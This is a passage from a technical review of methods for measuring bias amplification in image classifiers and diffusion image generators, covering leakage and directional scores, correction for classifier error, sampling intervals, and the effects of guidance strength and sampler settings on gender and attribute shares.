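Taking absolute values removes the sign. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, show that *s* drops out of the formula, so weakening a correlation by 10 points gets the same score as strengthening it by 10. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang acknowledge this and suggest reporting signed and absolute scores together. The absolute score fits the definition in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, which counts any shift away from the training proportions as amplification, even one that makes the output more balanced.

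Absolute values also turn random error into apparent amplification. Even if a generator reproduces a rate of 50% perfectly, samples of 100 images will miss it by about 4 points on average. Over many prompts, these errors mostly cancel in a signed score but accumulate in an absolute one.

The signs of the changes for individual prompts can reveal a general lean towards one group, like FitBERT's towards "he", even when it largely cancels out in an average. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark for text-to-image models, includes a factor that distinguishes a general lean from stereotyping. The factor moves towards 0 when the outputs for contrasting prompts deviate in the same direction, such as too many white people for both "rich" and "poor", and towards 1 when they deviate in opposite directions. *BiasIG* attributes a general lean to imbalance in the training data as a whole. That's plausible, but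 the factor can't establish it because it only compares outputs with reference proportions.

### When the labels are already balanced

If women and men each appear in half of the cooking images, cooking isn't associated with either gender, so count-based scores have no correlation to measure. The directional score from activity to gender is zero whatever the model predicts, because the changes for women and men are equal and opposite.

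Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, measured something else, called leakage. They trained a second classifier, the attacker, to guess a person's gender from the labels for the objects or activity in the image. If the attacker does better with the model's predictions than with human labels, the predictions reveal more about gender:

leakage amplification = attacker's accuracy on the model's predictions − attacker's accuracy on equally inaccurate human labels

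Some of the human labels were flipped at random until the full set matched the model's performance, because ordinary mistakes also affect how much the labels reveal.

With balanced COCO data, the attacker was right 63.22% of the time using the model's predictions and 52.85% using the matched human labels. With balanced imSitu data, the figures were 74.83% and 53.20%. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. The gaps of about 10 and 22 points were similar to the gaps without balancing. Wang and colleagues suggest that models pick up on unlabelled features. For example, if children appear more often with women and also in many cooking images, a model may associate children with cooking and so predict cooking more often for women.

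The gaps may be overstated, however, because the attacker received the model's raw numerical score for every label but only yes-or-no versions of the human labels. Raw scores also show how confident the model was, which could help the attacker even if the model's final answers revealed nothing extra. The measured leakage depends on the choice of attacker too, since a weak one will miss some of it.

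*Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (2022) adapts leakage to captions in a score called LIC and warns that a model that scores zero may still be biased. Nair and colleagues found that LIC depends heavily on the network that converts captions into numbers for the attacker. Their own score varied about 60% to 84% less on average when they changed that network.

Tokas and colleagues developed Directional Predictability Amplification (DPA) to combine leakage with direction. To measure the influence of objects on gender, one attacker uses the true object labels to predict people's true gender, and another uses the same labels to predict the gender that the model assigned. If *D* is the accuracy for true gender and *M* the accuracy for the model's output, then

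DPA = (*M* − *D*) / (*M* + *D*)

Here too they first match the accuracy of the true labels to that of the model. Dividing by the sum keeps the score between −1 and 1 and gives more weight to an increase when the data had little bias to begin with. They compare a rise from 0 to 0.05 with a rise from 0.90 to 0.95. The formula gives 1 for the first and 0.05/1.85, or about 0.03, for the second. The paper gives "about 0.06" for the second, but that is the ordinary relative increase, 0.05/0.90.

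As the example also shows, any rise from zero gets the maximum score of 1, even a rise to 0.001. *D* will rarely be zero if it measures accuracy, because guessing between two equally common groups already gives 0.5.

DPA detected a change that the directional score missed. When Tokas and colleagues covered more and more of the people in balanced COCO images, DPA rose from 0.023 to 0.104, while the directional score stayed at zero. But DPA can also find bias where most people would see none. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job and the employer hires 50 men and 25 women. The directional score treats these data as unbiased because both hiring rates are 25%, but DPA treats them as biased because the counts are unequal. Tokas and colleagues recommend the directional score in this case. DPA also gives only one total for all the groups and labels, so it can't show which pairing caused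 a change.

The scores can even disagree in sign. Tokas and colleagues trained a simple classifier on COMPAS, a dataset of people who had been arrested, to predict their race and whether police would arrest them again within two years. In the direction from rearrest to race, the directional score was −0.078, the multi-attribute score was +0.078, and DPA was +0.063. They attribute DPA's positive sign to the accuracy matching, which randomly flipped 31% of the true race labels. The classifier's output was less biased than the original data but more biased than the data with these random errors added, so whether it amplified bias depends on which of the two is the baseline.

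### What changes for a generator

A labelling model predicts both the object and the gender, and a researcher can check each prediction against the photograph. With a generator, the researcher chooses the prompt, and no single output is right or wrong about an open attribute. There is no equivalent of predicting too many keyboards in images of men, because the prompt has already settled whether there should be a keyboard. The only direction left to measure is from the prompt to the attribute:

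change = attribute's share of the outputs for a prompt − its conditional rate in the training data

A researcher could also ask for "a woman" and count the occupations that appear. That would still measure how a prompt influences an open attribute, but the prompt and the conditional rate would be different.

Accuracy matching doesn't apply either, since the outputs have no correct answers to match. Leakage may still be useful for text, where bias can appear in wording that a list of attributes would miss. Nair and colleagues selected human captions in which objects such as beds and umbrellas were balanced across genders, but the verbs differed between men and women. Object-counting scores found no bias, even when each verb was nine times as common for one gender as for the other. Their attacker-based measure detected the difference.

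Roos and colleagues use a simple prompt-to-attribute score for diffusion models. They decide in advance which attribute goes with each prompt, such as "young" with women and "old" with men in one dataset, and calculate the share of outputs that match. If this share is higher than in the training data, the model has amplified the correlation. But averaging the share over prompts can hide an overall lean toward one attribute.

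The score should include only outputs that show the requested content. If a prompt for a mechanic produces a man in a suit at a desk, his gender is weak evidence of how the model depicts mechanics. Roos and colleagues kept an image from Stable Diffusion only if a detector found exactly one face, clearly visible and away from the edges. This filter makes gender easier to label, but it doesn't check whether the person looks like the lawyer requested in the prompt.

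A stricter check could introduce its own bias. Suppose 20 of 100 images for "mechanic" show women, and an automatic checker rejects half of the women but none of the men because it also associates mechanics with men. The measured share of women would fall from 20% to 11%, and the checker would have caused the apparent amplification. Reporting how many images of each group the checker rejected would help reveal this.

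### Percentage points or log-odds

The size of a change also depends on the scale. Going from 50% to 60% is a larger step in percentage points than going from 90% to 95%, but a smaller one in log-odds.

| Change in an attribute's share | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 0.41 |
| 50% to 66% | 16 | 0.66 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 0.75 |
| 94.9% to 98.7% | 3.8 | 1.41 |
| 82.4% to 98.4% | 16 | 2.58 |

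The last two rows are real cases. Roos and colleagues found that the share of men among Stable Diffusion's lawyers varied from 94.9% to 98.7% depending on the number of sampling steps. That is only 3.8 points, but the share of women fell by about three quarters, from 5.1% to 1.3%. The last row is the change for mechanics between the training images and the face prompt in Seshadri and colleagues' study. It is the same size in points as a change from 50% to 66%, but about four times as large in log-odds.

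Percentage points are easier to understand, and they show how many images are affected. If the share of women falls by 10 points, a user who generates 100 images will see about ten fewer women. But shares near 0% or 100% have less room to become more extreme. If men make up 95% of the training images for an occupation, the model can add at most 5 points of skew, even if it stops drawing women. An average in points therefore gives little weight to the most skewed occupations.

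Log-odds are better for comparing how strongly a model changed correlations that started at different rates. They also suit studying the mechanism of amplification, because temperature and the exaggeration formula described earlier both act on the log-odds scale.

The main weakness of log-odds is that they become infinite at 0% and 100%, which are common results for generated images. A standard fix is to add half an image to each count, but the score is still unstable near the extremes. With 100 images, no women gives log-odds of −5.30 and one woman gives −4.19, so one image changes the score about as much as going from 50% to 75% women. Near an even split, one more woman would change it by only 0.04. The fix also makes the score depend on the sample size, since no women in 500 images gives −6.91.

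It makes sense to report the original counts along with both scales, and to draw conclusions from log-odds only when each group appears more than a few times.

### Matching the score to the question

A signed change for each prompt is the best starting point for most studies of image generators, because readers who also have the baseline rates can calculate the other summaries from it. The table lists which score suits each question.

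| Question | Suitable score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output more skewed than the data? | BiasAmp-MALS or its absolute-value relative | Can count an exaggerated association as a reduction |
| Did the model exaggerate the link between prompt and attribute? | Directional score, from prompt to attribute | Sign depends on which images the overall rate covers |
| How far did the output move in any direction, including for combinations of attributes? | Multi-attribute score | Loses the sign and counts random error as change |
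| Is the shift a stereotype or a general lean? | Signed changes for contrasting prompts, as in *BiasIG* | Doesn't identify the cause |
| Does the output reveal gender through features nobody labelled? | Leakage amplification | Depends on the attacker and has no direction |
| Did a labelling model amplify bias despite balanced labels, and in which direction? | DPA | Needs correct labels and gives only a net result |
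| How many outputs changed? | Percentage points | Little room for change near 0% and 100% |
| How strongly did the model alter correlations that started at different rates? | Log-odds | Unstable near 0% and 100% |

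## Labelling outputs and estimating the error

Every amplification score compares two measured percentages, and an error in either one can look like amplification. Suppose that women make up 10% of both the training images and the generated images for an occupation, so the model has amplified nothing. An attribute classifier, the program that labels each person as a man or a woman, is right about 95% of the women in both sets. It is right about 95% of the men in the training images but 99% of the men in the generated ones, perhaps because the generated images are cleaner. The measured shares of women are then 14.0% in the training images and 10.4% in the generated ones, an apparent amplification of 3.6 points. For comparison, Seshadri and colleagues still found 4.35 points of amplification in their Stable Diffusion study after matching captions to prompts.

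### Classifier error

The fraction of women that a classifier recognises is its sensitivity, and the fraction of men it recognises is its specificity. The measured share of women is

measured share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

"True" here means the label that careful human raters would give, since a generated person has no gender apart from how they look. In every 100 training photographs, the classifier correctly labels 9.5 of the 10 women and mislabels 4.5 of the 90 men as women, so it counts 14 women. In every 100 generated images, it mislabels only 0.9 men. The error rate on men affects the count more than the error rate on women because there are nine times as many men.

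If a classifier has the same error rates on both sets, its errors can hide some amplification but can't make it appear where there is none. The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), a quantity called Youden's J. If sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, J is 0.9, and a real fall from 25% to 10% is measured as a fall from 27.5% to 14.0%.

To measure classifier error, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, 2023) had people label about 9,000 images from each of two face generators. By their labels, women made up 64.2% of the faces from one generator, StyleGAN2. A classifier with about 97% accuracy gave an estimate of 61.0%, and one with 86% accuracy gave 53.2%, which would make a skewed generator look nearly balanced.

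A classifier's average accuracy is a poor guide to the error in the share it measures. Two classifiers for black hair were each right about 88% of the time, but gave shares of 59.9% and 56.6% when the true share was 64.3%. The error also changes with the true share, because mistakes in the two directions cancel out at an even split but not when one group is larger. When Teo and colleagues tested a black-hair classifier on real photographs mixed in known proportions, it measured 50.0% when half the people had black hair, but 80.3% when 90% did.

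Teo and colleagues point out that some published improvements in fairness are smaller than the measurement error they found. That criticism is too harsh when the same classifier measured both models, because much of the error then cancels. In their own reanalysis of one balancing method, the measured share of women fell from 72.7% to 68.0% and the corrected share from 73.8% to 69.0%, so the correction changed the improvement by only 0.1 percentage points.

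For amplification, it matters most whether the classifier works equally well on real and generated images. Teo and colleagues found that its accuracy for each gender differed by at most 1.7 points between real faces and those from the two generators. CLIP recognised 97.5% of men in real celebrity photographs and 97% to 98% in Stable Diffusion's faces. This is reassuring for close-up faces, although a 1.7-point gap in specificity would still create about 1.5 points of false change when 90% of the people are men. Photographs of people at work are harder to label, and the gap there could be larger. Seshadri and colleagues cite CLIP's accuracy of over 95% on FairFace, but FairFace contains real photographs, so this figure doesn't measure CLIP's accuracy on generated images.

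### Correcting for classifier error

If the error rates are known, solving the equation above for the true share gives

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation and credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). In the opening example, the formula gives 0.090/0.90 = 10% for the training images and 0.094/0.94 = 10% for the generated ones. For StyleGAN2, the same correction raised one classifier's estimate from 61.0% to 63.8% and the other's from 53.2% to 63.6%. Attributes with more than two groups need a set of linear equations instead of the single formula, and a table of how often the classifier mistakes each group for each of the others.

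The correction needs a calibration set, a sample of hand-labelled images. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same requirement for language models that grade other models' answers. An amplification study needs two such sets, one of training images and one of generated images. In the opening example, applying the training images' error rates to the generated images would give a corrected share of 6% rather than 10% and increase the false amplification from 3.6 to 4.0 points.

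Sharing a calibration set can even reverse a comparison between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines a judge whose J was 0.09 on one model's answers to biology questions and 0.38 on another's. Applying a shared correction to both models' biology answers led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and checking that the values are similar before sharing calibration across models.

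Calibration sets also have to be fairly large. With 100 hand-labelled men and a specificity of 95%, the margin of error on specificity is about 4.3 points, which in the opening example adds the same margin to the corrected share. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 1,800 men. Errors in sensitivity affect the corrected share only a ninth as much, because women are rare in that example. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tried the correction with only three labelled examples of one kind, and three of its four corrected shares were below zero.

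A weak classifier causes a similar problem, because dividing by a small J magnifies errors in the measured share. Zhang and colleagues tested the general-purpose model Llama 3.2-Vision 11B as a labeller for celebrity faces. It averaged 77% accuracy, compared with 92% for a classifier trained on the dataset, and fell below 70% for several attributes, including "young". If a classifier is right 70% of the time for both groups, J is 0.4 and the correction multiplies errors in the measured share by 2.5.

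A confidence interval for the corrected share should include the uncertainty in the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this with a bootstrap of 10,000 rounds. Each round resamples the data, draws new values for sensitivity and specificity from the range that the calibration sample allows, and applies the correction. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The bootstrap resamples whole scientific papers because comparisons from the same paper are related. In an image study, the equivalent would be to resample whole prompts.

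Another estimator starts from the hand labels and uses the classifier only to refine them:

estimate = share in the hand-labelled sample + λ × (classifier's share in the full set − classifier's share in the hand-labelled sample)

The weight λ is chosen to reduce the variance. This estimator, called PPI++, remained stable in Fiedler's simulations when J was low, but it requires a separate labelled sample for each model. That requirement is probably acceptable here, since an amplification study should label both sets anyway.

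The people who label the calibration set shouldn't see the classifier's answer. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed it, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls the human labels towards the classifier's.

### Attributes without a clear dividing line

Most people agree about whether someone is wearing glasses, but not about whether someone looks young. This difference in agreement affects the shifts that Zhang and colleagues measured in their unprompted, unguided image models. They trained diffusion models on CelebA, a set of over 200,000 celebrity photographs, and DeepFashion, a set of over 800,000 clothing images. They also compared three sizes of diffusion model with BigGAN, an older kind of generator trained against a network that is itself trained to detect the generator's fakes, on CelebA.

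The researchers saved copies of each model during training and generated 10,000 images from each copy. They labelled those images and a held-out set of real ones with the same classifier. The shift for an attribute is the absolute difference between the share of generated images labelled with it and the share of real images labelled with it. The table gives the average shifts for the large diffusion model.

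| Dataset | Clear-cut attributes | Graded attributes |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.71 points (e.g. eyeglasses, hats) | 3.25 points (e.g. young, big nose) |
| DeepFashion | 0.98 points (e.g. denim, stripes) | 4.73 points (e.g. loose, tight) |

A classifier gives each image a score and applies the label if the score is above a boundary. If every score rises by a small amount δ, the images that were less than δ below the boundary gain the label. Their share is roughly δ times the density of scores at the boundary.

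Suppose the scores for "young" form a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the boundary in the middle. Raising every score by 0.1 changes the label of about 4% of the images. If the scores for eyeglasses instead form two such curves of equal size, centred 3 units on either side of the boundary, the same rise changes only about 0.04% of the labels. A generator that makes skin slightly smoother could therefore appear to increase the share of young people by 4 percentage points, even if hardly any face looks different.

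Zhang and colleagues used the density at the boundary to sort the attributes into the two groups, so the gap in the table is not independent evidence for this explanation. They do find some outside support in an earlier study, in which two people labelled 1,000 CelebA images and agreed at least 85% of the time on nearly all of the clear-cut attributes. But the grouping also depends on the classifier. With a different classifier, blond hair, fringes and stubble moved from the clear-cut group to the graded one.

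A small shift can also mean that the classifier fails to detect the attribute. On DeepFashion, it missed every leather garment and every square neckline in the validation set, yet its accuracy was 98% for leather and 99% for square necklines because both are rare. Both are among the seven clear-cut attributes included in the 0.98 average.

Some of the shift in the CelebA figures may come from the choice of people rather than from the model, because the held-out photographs show different celebrities from the training photographs. The shifts are also absolute values, so they don't show whether the model made common attributes more common.

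The boundary doesn't explain all of the shift. The same classifier labelled the images from BigGAN and the large diffusion model, yet BigGAN shifted attributes considerably more. The two models had similar image-quality scores, so a generator can evidently produce good images and still get the proportions of attributes wrong. The small diffusion model also shifted attributes more than the large one.

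Gender is one of the clear-cut attributes, so the studies of gender and occupation probably avoid most of this problem. Studies of age, attractiveness or body shape are more likely to have it. For those attributes, it would help to report the average or full distribution of classifier scores as well as the percentage above the boundary.

### Where to put the threshold

The threshold for choosing between labels can itself produce amplification. Wang and Russakovsky reanalysed Zhao and colleagues' released predictions for the COCO photographs, in which the model had labelled 75.6% of the people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. Moving the threshold until the predicted share of men matched the true share reduced the measured amplification from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' method for reducing amplification only brought it down to 0.021.

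Nearly all of the average amplification in this case came from the model's general tendency to choose the label "man". The model did label too many people as men at its default threshold, so the amplification was real in that sense. But changing the threshold alone removed it, which suggests that the average was weak evidence of whether the model had exaggerated the links between gender and particular objects.

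For a generator, the threshold belongs to the classifier that labels the images, not to the generator itself. A researcher can set it on hand-labelled real images so that the classifier assigns the correct share of images to each group. The threshold should then stay fixed for the generated images, subject to the correction above. Adjusting it until the generated share matched the training share would hide any real amplification.

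### How many images, training runs and prompts

Even a perfect classifier can only label a sample of the outputs, so the estimated share of each group has sampling error. Roos and colleagues use Clopper-Pearson intervals, which suit generated images because they still work when a group is very rare. The lower limit is the true share at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the share at which a count at least as low would occur 2.5% of the time.

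| Women in the sample | Measured share | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 0 of 500 | 0% | 0% to 0.7% |
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| 50 of 500 | 10% | 7.5% to 13.0% |

A generator that produces no women in 100 images could still have a true share of women above 3%. The training share also needs an interval if it is estimated from a sample, and measuring amplification requires an interval for the difference between the two shares.

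These intervals don't account for classifier error, which is more easily mistaken for a real difference when samples are large. In the opening example, with 500 images in each set, the false difference of 3.6 points wouldn't be statistically significant for a single occupation. Averaged over 62 occupations with the same false difference, it would be about 14 times its standard error.

A confidence interval also doesn't help if the baseline is unclear. Roos and colleagues say that age and gender are correlated in 95% of the images in BFFHQ, a set of face images, but a figure caption gives 99.5%. If the correlation appeared in 97% of a generator's outputs, that would be amplification relative to 95% but de-amplification relative to 99.5%.

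An interval calculated from one model's images also doesn't show how much the result would change if someone retrained the model. Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of image classifier five times each. Accuracy was stable enough to rank the three kinds, but the amplification scores varied so much between runs that their intervals overlapped. They also surveyed recent fairness papers and found that 25 of 48 reported a fairness measure without error bars.

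Zhang and colleagues got more stable results with their diffusion models. Three training runs from different random starts generally ended with similar shares. Few researchers can afford to retrain a model as large as Stable Diffusion. A study of one released version can describe that version well but is weaker evidence about the training method.

The wording of the prompt can matter more than any of this. Teo and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo with the face of" someone, referred to by one of four neutral phrases, and had people label about 2,000 images in total.

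| Phrase | Share of women, labelled by hand |
|---|---|
| an individual | 18.6% |
| one person | 22.6% |
| a human being | 26.2% |
| a person | 54.8% |

The average across the four phrases is 31%. Each phrase's figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, assuming the images were divided evenly between the phrases. But if we treat the four phrases as a random sample of all the neutral phrases someone might use, the 95% interval for the average is about 4% to 57%. Generating more images for the same four prompts would barely narrow this interval. A study of how a model depicts engineers in general should therefore use more wordings, with fewer images for each.

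### Why absolute values exaggerate amplification

The absolute-value score counts random error in a balanced share as skew, and smaller samples have more random error. Suppose women make up exactly half of both the training data and the model's output. The share of women will differ from 50% by an average of 5.6 points in a sample of 50 generated images, and by an average of 1.8 points in a sample of 500 training images. The expected amplification score is the difference, 3.8 points, even though the model has not amplified anything.

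The two errors cancel if the samples are the same size, and the bias changes sign if the training sample is smaller. When Seshadri and colleagues removed captions that state gender, they compared about 202 training images per occupation with up to 500 generated ones. For a perfectly balanced occupation, those sample sizes would lower the expected score by about 1 point, so the restriction could make amplification look slightly smaller than it is. The bias shrinks quickly as the true share moves away from 50%. With 50 images, it is negligible once the share reaches about 70%.

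The errors do not cancel in scores that average the absolute difference between the output and the data, such as the shifts that Zhang and colleagues report. With 10,000 generated images and about 20,000 held-out ones, sampling error alone would produce an average shift of about 0.2 points for an attribute with a true share of 5%, and 0.5 points if the true share is 50%. These shifts are a noticeable part of the 0.71-point average shift for clear-cut attributes on CelebA, but a small part of the 3.25-point average shift for graded ones.

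One way to measure the bias is to pool the labels from both sets, shuffle them, divide them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculate the score. Repeating this many times shows what score to expect when the model has changed nothing. A signed score avoids most of the bias if the researcher uses a separate sample of the data to decide which direction counts as amplification.

### Which images and occupations get counted

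Researchers usually discard images that they can't label reliably, and the cut-offs vary. Roos and colleagues required at least 95% confidence from their face detector for Stable Diffusion's images, and more than 99.9% for those from their BFFHQ model. Seshadri and colleagues' filter also depended on CLIP's confidence about gender.

Filters like these are harmless if they remove the same fraction of each group. Otherwise,

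odds of a woman among the images kept = true odds × (fraction of women kept / fraction of men kept)

Using the same filter for the training images and the generated images doesn't guarantee that this ratio is the same in both. A classifier that associates mechanics with men might be less confident about female mechanics, and the effect might be stronger in generated images, where faces can be less distinct. Hand-labelling a sample of the discarded images would show whether this has happened. Without that, a researcher can at least calculate the result twice, first assuming that every discarded image shows a woman and then that every one shows a man. If 100 of 500 images were discarded and 40 of the other 400 show women, the true share of women could be anywhere from 8% to 28%.

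Excluding occupations whose skew changed direction, as Seshadri and colleagues did, can also distort the average, because it selects occupations by their results. For example, if four occupations are each 55% women in the training data and 35%, 45%, 65% and 75% women in the output, the average output is still 55%. Leaving out the two that changed direction raises the average output to 70%, which makes it look as though the model amplified the skew by 15 points.

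In the study, excluding occupations that changed direction may in some cases have lowered the average absolute-value score instead of raising it. "Supervisor", for example, ended up much further from an even split than it started, so including it would have raised the average. It is safest to report how many occupations changed direction and to give the average with and without them.

Picking the most extreme cases causes a related problem. Suppose a model is equally likely to draw a woman or a man for each of several hundred occupations, and the training data are also balanced. A researcher generates 50 images per occupation and writes about the 10% of occupations with the highest share of women. By luck alone, those occupations will average about 62% women, an apparent amplification of 12 percentage points. In a new set of images, they would average about 50%. Statisticians call this regression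 to the mean.

If researchers pick the occupations that look most skewed in a small sample of the training data, part of that skew is due to chance, and a model that reproduces the full training data perfectly will seem to reduce it. Seshadri and colleagues limited this risk by including mostly male, balanced and mostly female occupations. Studies that focus on the most skewed occupations should use one sample to choose them and another to measure their skew.

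### A checklist for measuring amplification

- Hand-label some training images and some generated images, without showing the labellers the classifier's answers.
- Report sensitivity and specificity separately for the two sets, and give both raw and corrected shares.
- Set the classifier's threshold on real images and keep it fixed.
- For graded attributes, report the scores as well as the labels.
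- Use several wordings of each prompt, and resample the prompts as well as the images when calculating intervals.
- Calculate the score on shuffled labels to see how much amplification chance alone produces.
- Count the discarded images and excluded occupations, and show how the result changes if they are included.
- Choose occupations before looking at the results, or measure them again with new images.

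## Testing whether sampling settings cause the amplification

A diffusion model's output distribution depends on its sampling settings as well as its trained weights. These settings include the guidance strength, the number of denoising steps and the amount of fresh noise added during sampling. Any of them could change the share of women among generated engineers, and a researcher can test them without retraining the model or seeing its training data. Guidance is the obvious setting to test first, because its rule has the same form as the formula for exaggerating an association.

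### What guidance should do in theory

When a diffusion model predicts the noise in an image, the prediction also gives, up to a scaling factor, the direction in which the image would become more probable. In mathematical terms, this direction is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density. Guidance combines two such directions, one with the prompt and one without. Adding gradients of logarithms amounts to multiplying densities, so the combined direction leads towards images that are probable under a sharpened density, which Ramanan and Rajagopalan (2026), in *Probability-Flow Distillation*, write in an equivalent form:

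sharpened density ∝ P(image | prompt) × [P(image | prompt) / P(image)]^*w*

The ratio in brackets is large for images that the prompt makes much more likely than usual. To get from single images to the share of an attribute, assume that the prompt bears on the image only through that attribute. For engineers and gender, this means that the word "engineer" changes how many women appear but nothing about what the women or the men look like. The ratio is then the same for every image of a woman, namely the conditional rate of women divided by their overall rate. Adding up the sharpened density over all images of women, doing the same for men and dividing the first total by the second gives

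odds after guidance = conditional odds × (conditional odds / overall odds)^*w*

In log-odds, this is the earlier exaggeration formula with γ equal to *w*. Its rates are the ones the model learned, which match the training rates only if the model fits its data well.

The table applies the formula to an attribute with a conditional rate of 75%, or odds of 3.

| Overall rate | Share after guidance, *w* = 1 | Share after guidance, *w* = 6 |
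|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99.95% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 50% | 0.4% |

In all three rows, a clear majority of the images that match this prompt have the attribute, but guidance increases that share only in the first. Suppose that 90% of all the people in the training images are smiling, but only 75% of the surgeons are. Because surgeons smile less often than people overall, guidance reduces smiling further. At *w* = 1 only half of the generated surgeons smile, which counts as de-amplification, and at *w* = 6 almost none do. Guidance exaggerates what distinguishes images that match the prompt from other images, and this may not be what is common in the images that match.

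The assumption behind the formula rarely holds, since "engineer" also affects clothes, tools and surroundings. Suppose that women make up half of all images and half of the images of engineers, so the formula predicts no change. Suppose also that 60% of the male engineers and 20% of the female engineers wear hard hats, compared with 2% of both men and women overall. With *w* = 1, applying the sharpened density to the four combinations of gender and headgear lowers the share of women to 13%. Guidance favours hard hats, and most of the engineers wearing them are men, so it can skew an attribute that has no association with the prompt.

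### Why real samples depart from the formula

To draw exactly from the sharpened density, a sampler would need the noisy version of that density at every noise level. Guidance instead sharpens the noisy prompted and unprompted densities separately at each level. Sharpening after adding noise gives a different result from adding noise after sharpening, so guidance samples from a different distribution. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (Zhao and Schwing, 2025) cites several theoretical analyses that establish this and calls the opposite belief a popular misconception.

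Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, work out what happens along the path when the images for a prompt form several clusters, or modes. (Their weight ω equals 1 + *w*, so ω = 1 means no guidance.) They divide sampling into three stages:

- Early on, the image is mostly noise and the prediction reflects only the average of the clusters. Guidance pulls samples towards a point beyond that average, which favours the larger cluster.
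- In the middle, samples separate into clusters. The smaller cluster keeps a region from which every sample ends up in it, whatever the guidance weight, but few samples are still in that region.
- Towards the end, guidance draws the samples in each cluster closer together, which removes variation in fine details.

On this account, strong guidance makes minority modes rare mainly through its effect at the start of sampling. But the result for two clusters assumes that they are equally far from the centre of the unprompted distribution, and therefore equally probable without a prompt. Each then has an overall rate of 50%, and in that case the odds formula also predicts that the majority will grow. The analysis doesn't show what happens to a majority that is even more common overall, like the smiling surgeons.

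To test the early stage, Jin and colleagues generated images for the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean". Most of the bathrooms had large windows and cool colours when guidance was strong throughout or only at the start, but layouts and colours varied more when guidance was weak at the start. To test the late stage, they started from identical noise, made small random changes partway through and then finished sampling with either strong or weak guidance. In their example, a futuristic city, the average squared difference between the images was 0.0025 with strong late guidance and 0.0103 with weak late guidance.

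Their summary figures are less clear. Using ten network evaluations per image, a schedule with weak guidance at both ends and strong guidance in the middle scored 1.223 for diversity at ω = 9, while constant guidance scored 1.081. But under constant guidance the diversity score was no higher at ω = 3 (1.066) than at ω = 7 (1.105), although in theory stronger guidance reduces diversity. Garish colours may have inflated the score, since colour saturation doubled between ω = 3 and ω = 9. Diversity scores are also a poor substitute for counting an attribute, because a set of images of lawyers could vary in pose, lighting and background and still include no women.

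Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*, give a simpler demonstration with artificial data. They arranged 16 clusters in two rings, with 80% of the points in the inner ring and 20% in the outer one, and guided samples missed the outer ring. They also show Stable Diffusion 3 repeatedly producing nearly the same person and scene for open-ended prompts.

Zhao and Schwing describe the effect differently. In their experiments, guidance pushed samples away from the boundary between classes, where an image could belong to either. If pictures of female engineers look more like pictures for other prompts, they lie nearer to such a boundary than pictures of male engineers do, and guidance would tend to avoid them. This explanation fits the hard-hat example, but it extrapolates from experiments such as one with two groups of points on a line.

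### One model at many settings

Roos and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether sampling changes the skew of a fixed model. They trained small diffusion models on two datasets with built-in correlations. In Biased MNIST, each handwritten digit usually appears on its own background colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1. In BFFHQ, most young faces are female and most old faces are male. They also tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". They held each trained model fixed, varied only the sampler, and measured the share of images with the stereotyped attribute.

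| Setting increased | Digits | BFFHQ faces | Stable Diffusion, "lawyer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance weight | Share rises with two digits; inconsistent with ten | Share rises | – |
| Number of steps | Share rises, but only if the sampler injects noise | Share rises if the sampler injects noise | Share of men rises from 94.9% to 98.7%, even without injected noise |
| Amount of injected noise | Share rises | – | Same upward trend with steps at three noise levels |

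For the small models, the share could be lower or higher than in the training data. The same model de-amplified a correlation with weak guidance or few steps and amplified it with strong guidance or many steps. If an audit reported a single figure for the model, that figure would mostly reflect the choice of settings.

In the ten-digit experiment with guidance at *w* = 12, the model exaggerated the colours of the digits 0 to 5, under-represented those of 6 to 8 and never gave a 9 its grey background, although 90% of the nines in training had one. The colours of 0 to 5 are at the corners of the colour cube, where each of red, green and blue is either fully on or fully off. The colours of 6 to 8 are on its edges, and grey is at its centre. Roos and colleagues explain that guidance pushes samples away from the average colour of the whole dataset, which is close to grey, and towards the corners.

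The odds formula predicts the opposite. Grey is the background in about 10% of all images and 90% of the nines, so guidance should have made it almost universal for nines. The failure makes more sense given Jin and colleagues' first stage, when the noise hides individual colours and only averages matter. Attributes that vary along a scale, such as colour, brightness or age, may be especially prone to this, because the middle of the scale resembles the overall average even when it is distinctive of the prompt. The extreme combination of a weight of 12 and only 12 denoising steps may also have contributed.

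Roos and colleagues then switched to two digits, with red and green backgrounds, to make the problem symmetrical. If the digits are equally common, each colour has an overall rate of 50%, so the formula can only predict amplification. At a conditional rate of 90% and *w* = 1, it gives 98.8%. The results went in the predicted direction, but the experiment doesn't test whether guidance makes an attribute appear less often when it is common everywhere. Guidance also can't explain the shares below the training rate, because at *w* = 0 the formula gives the conditional rate.

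### How steps and injected noise change the share

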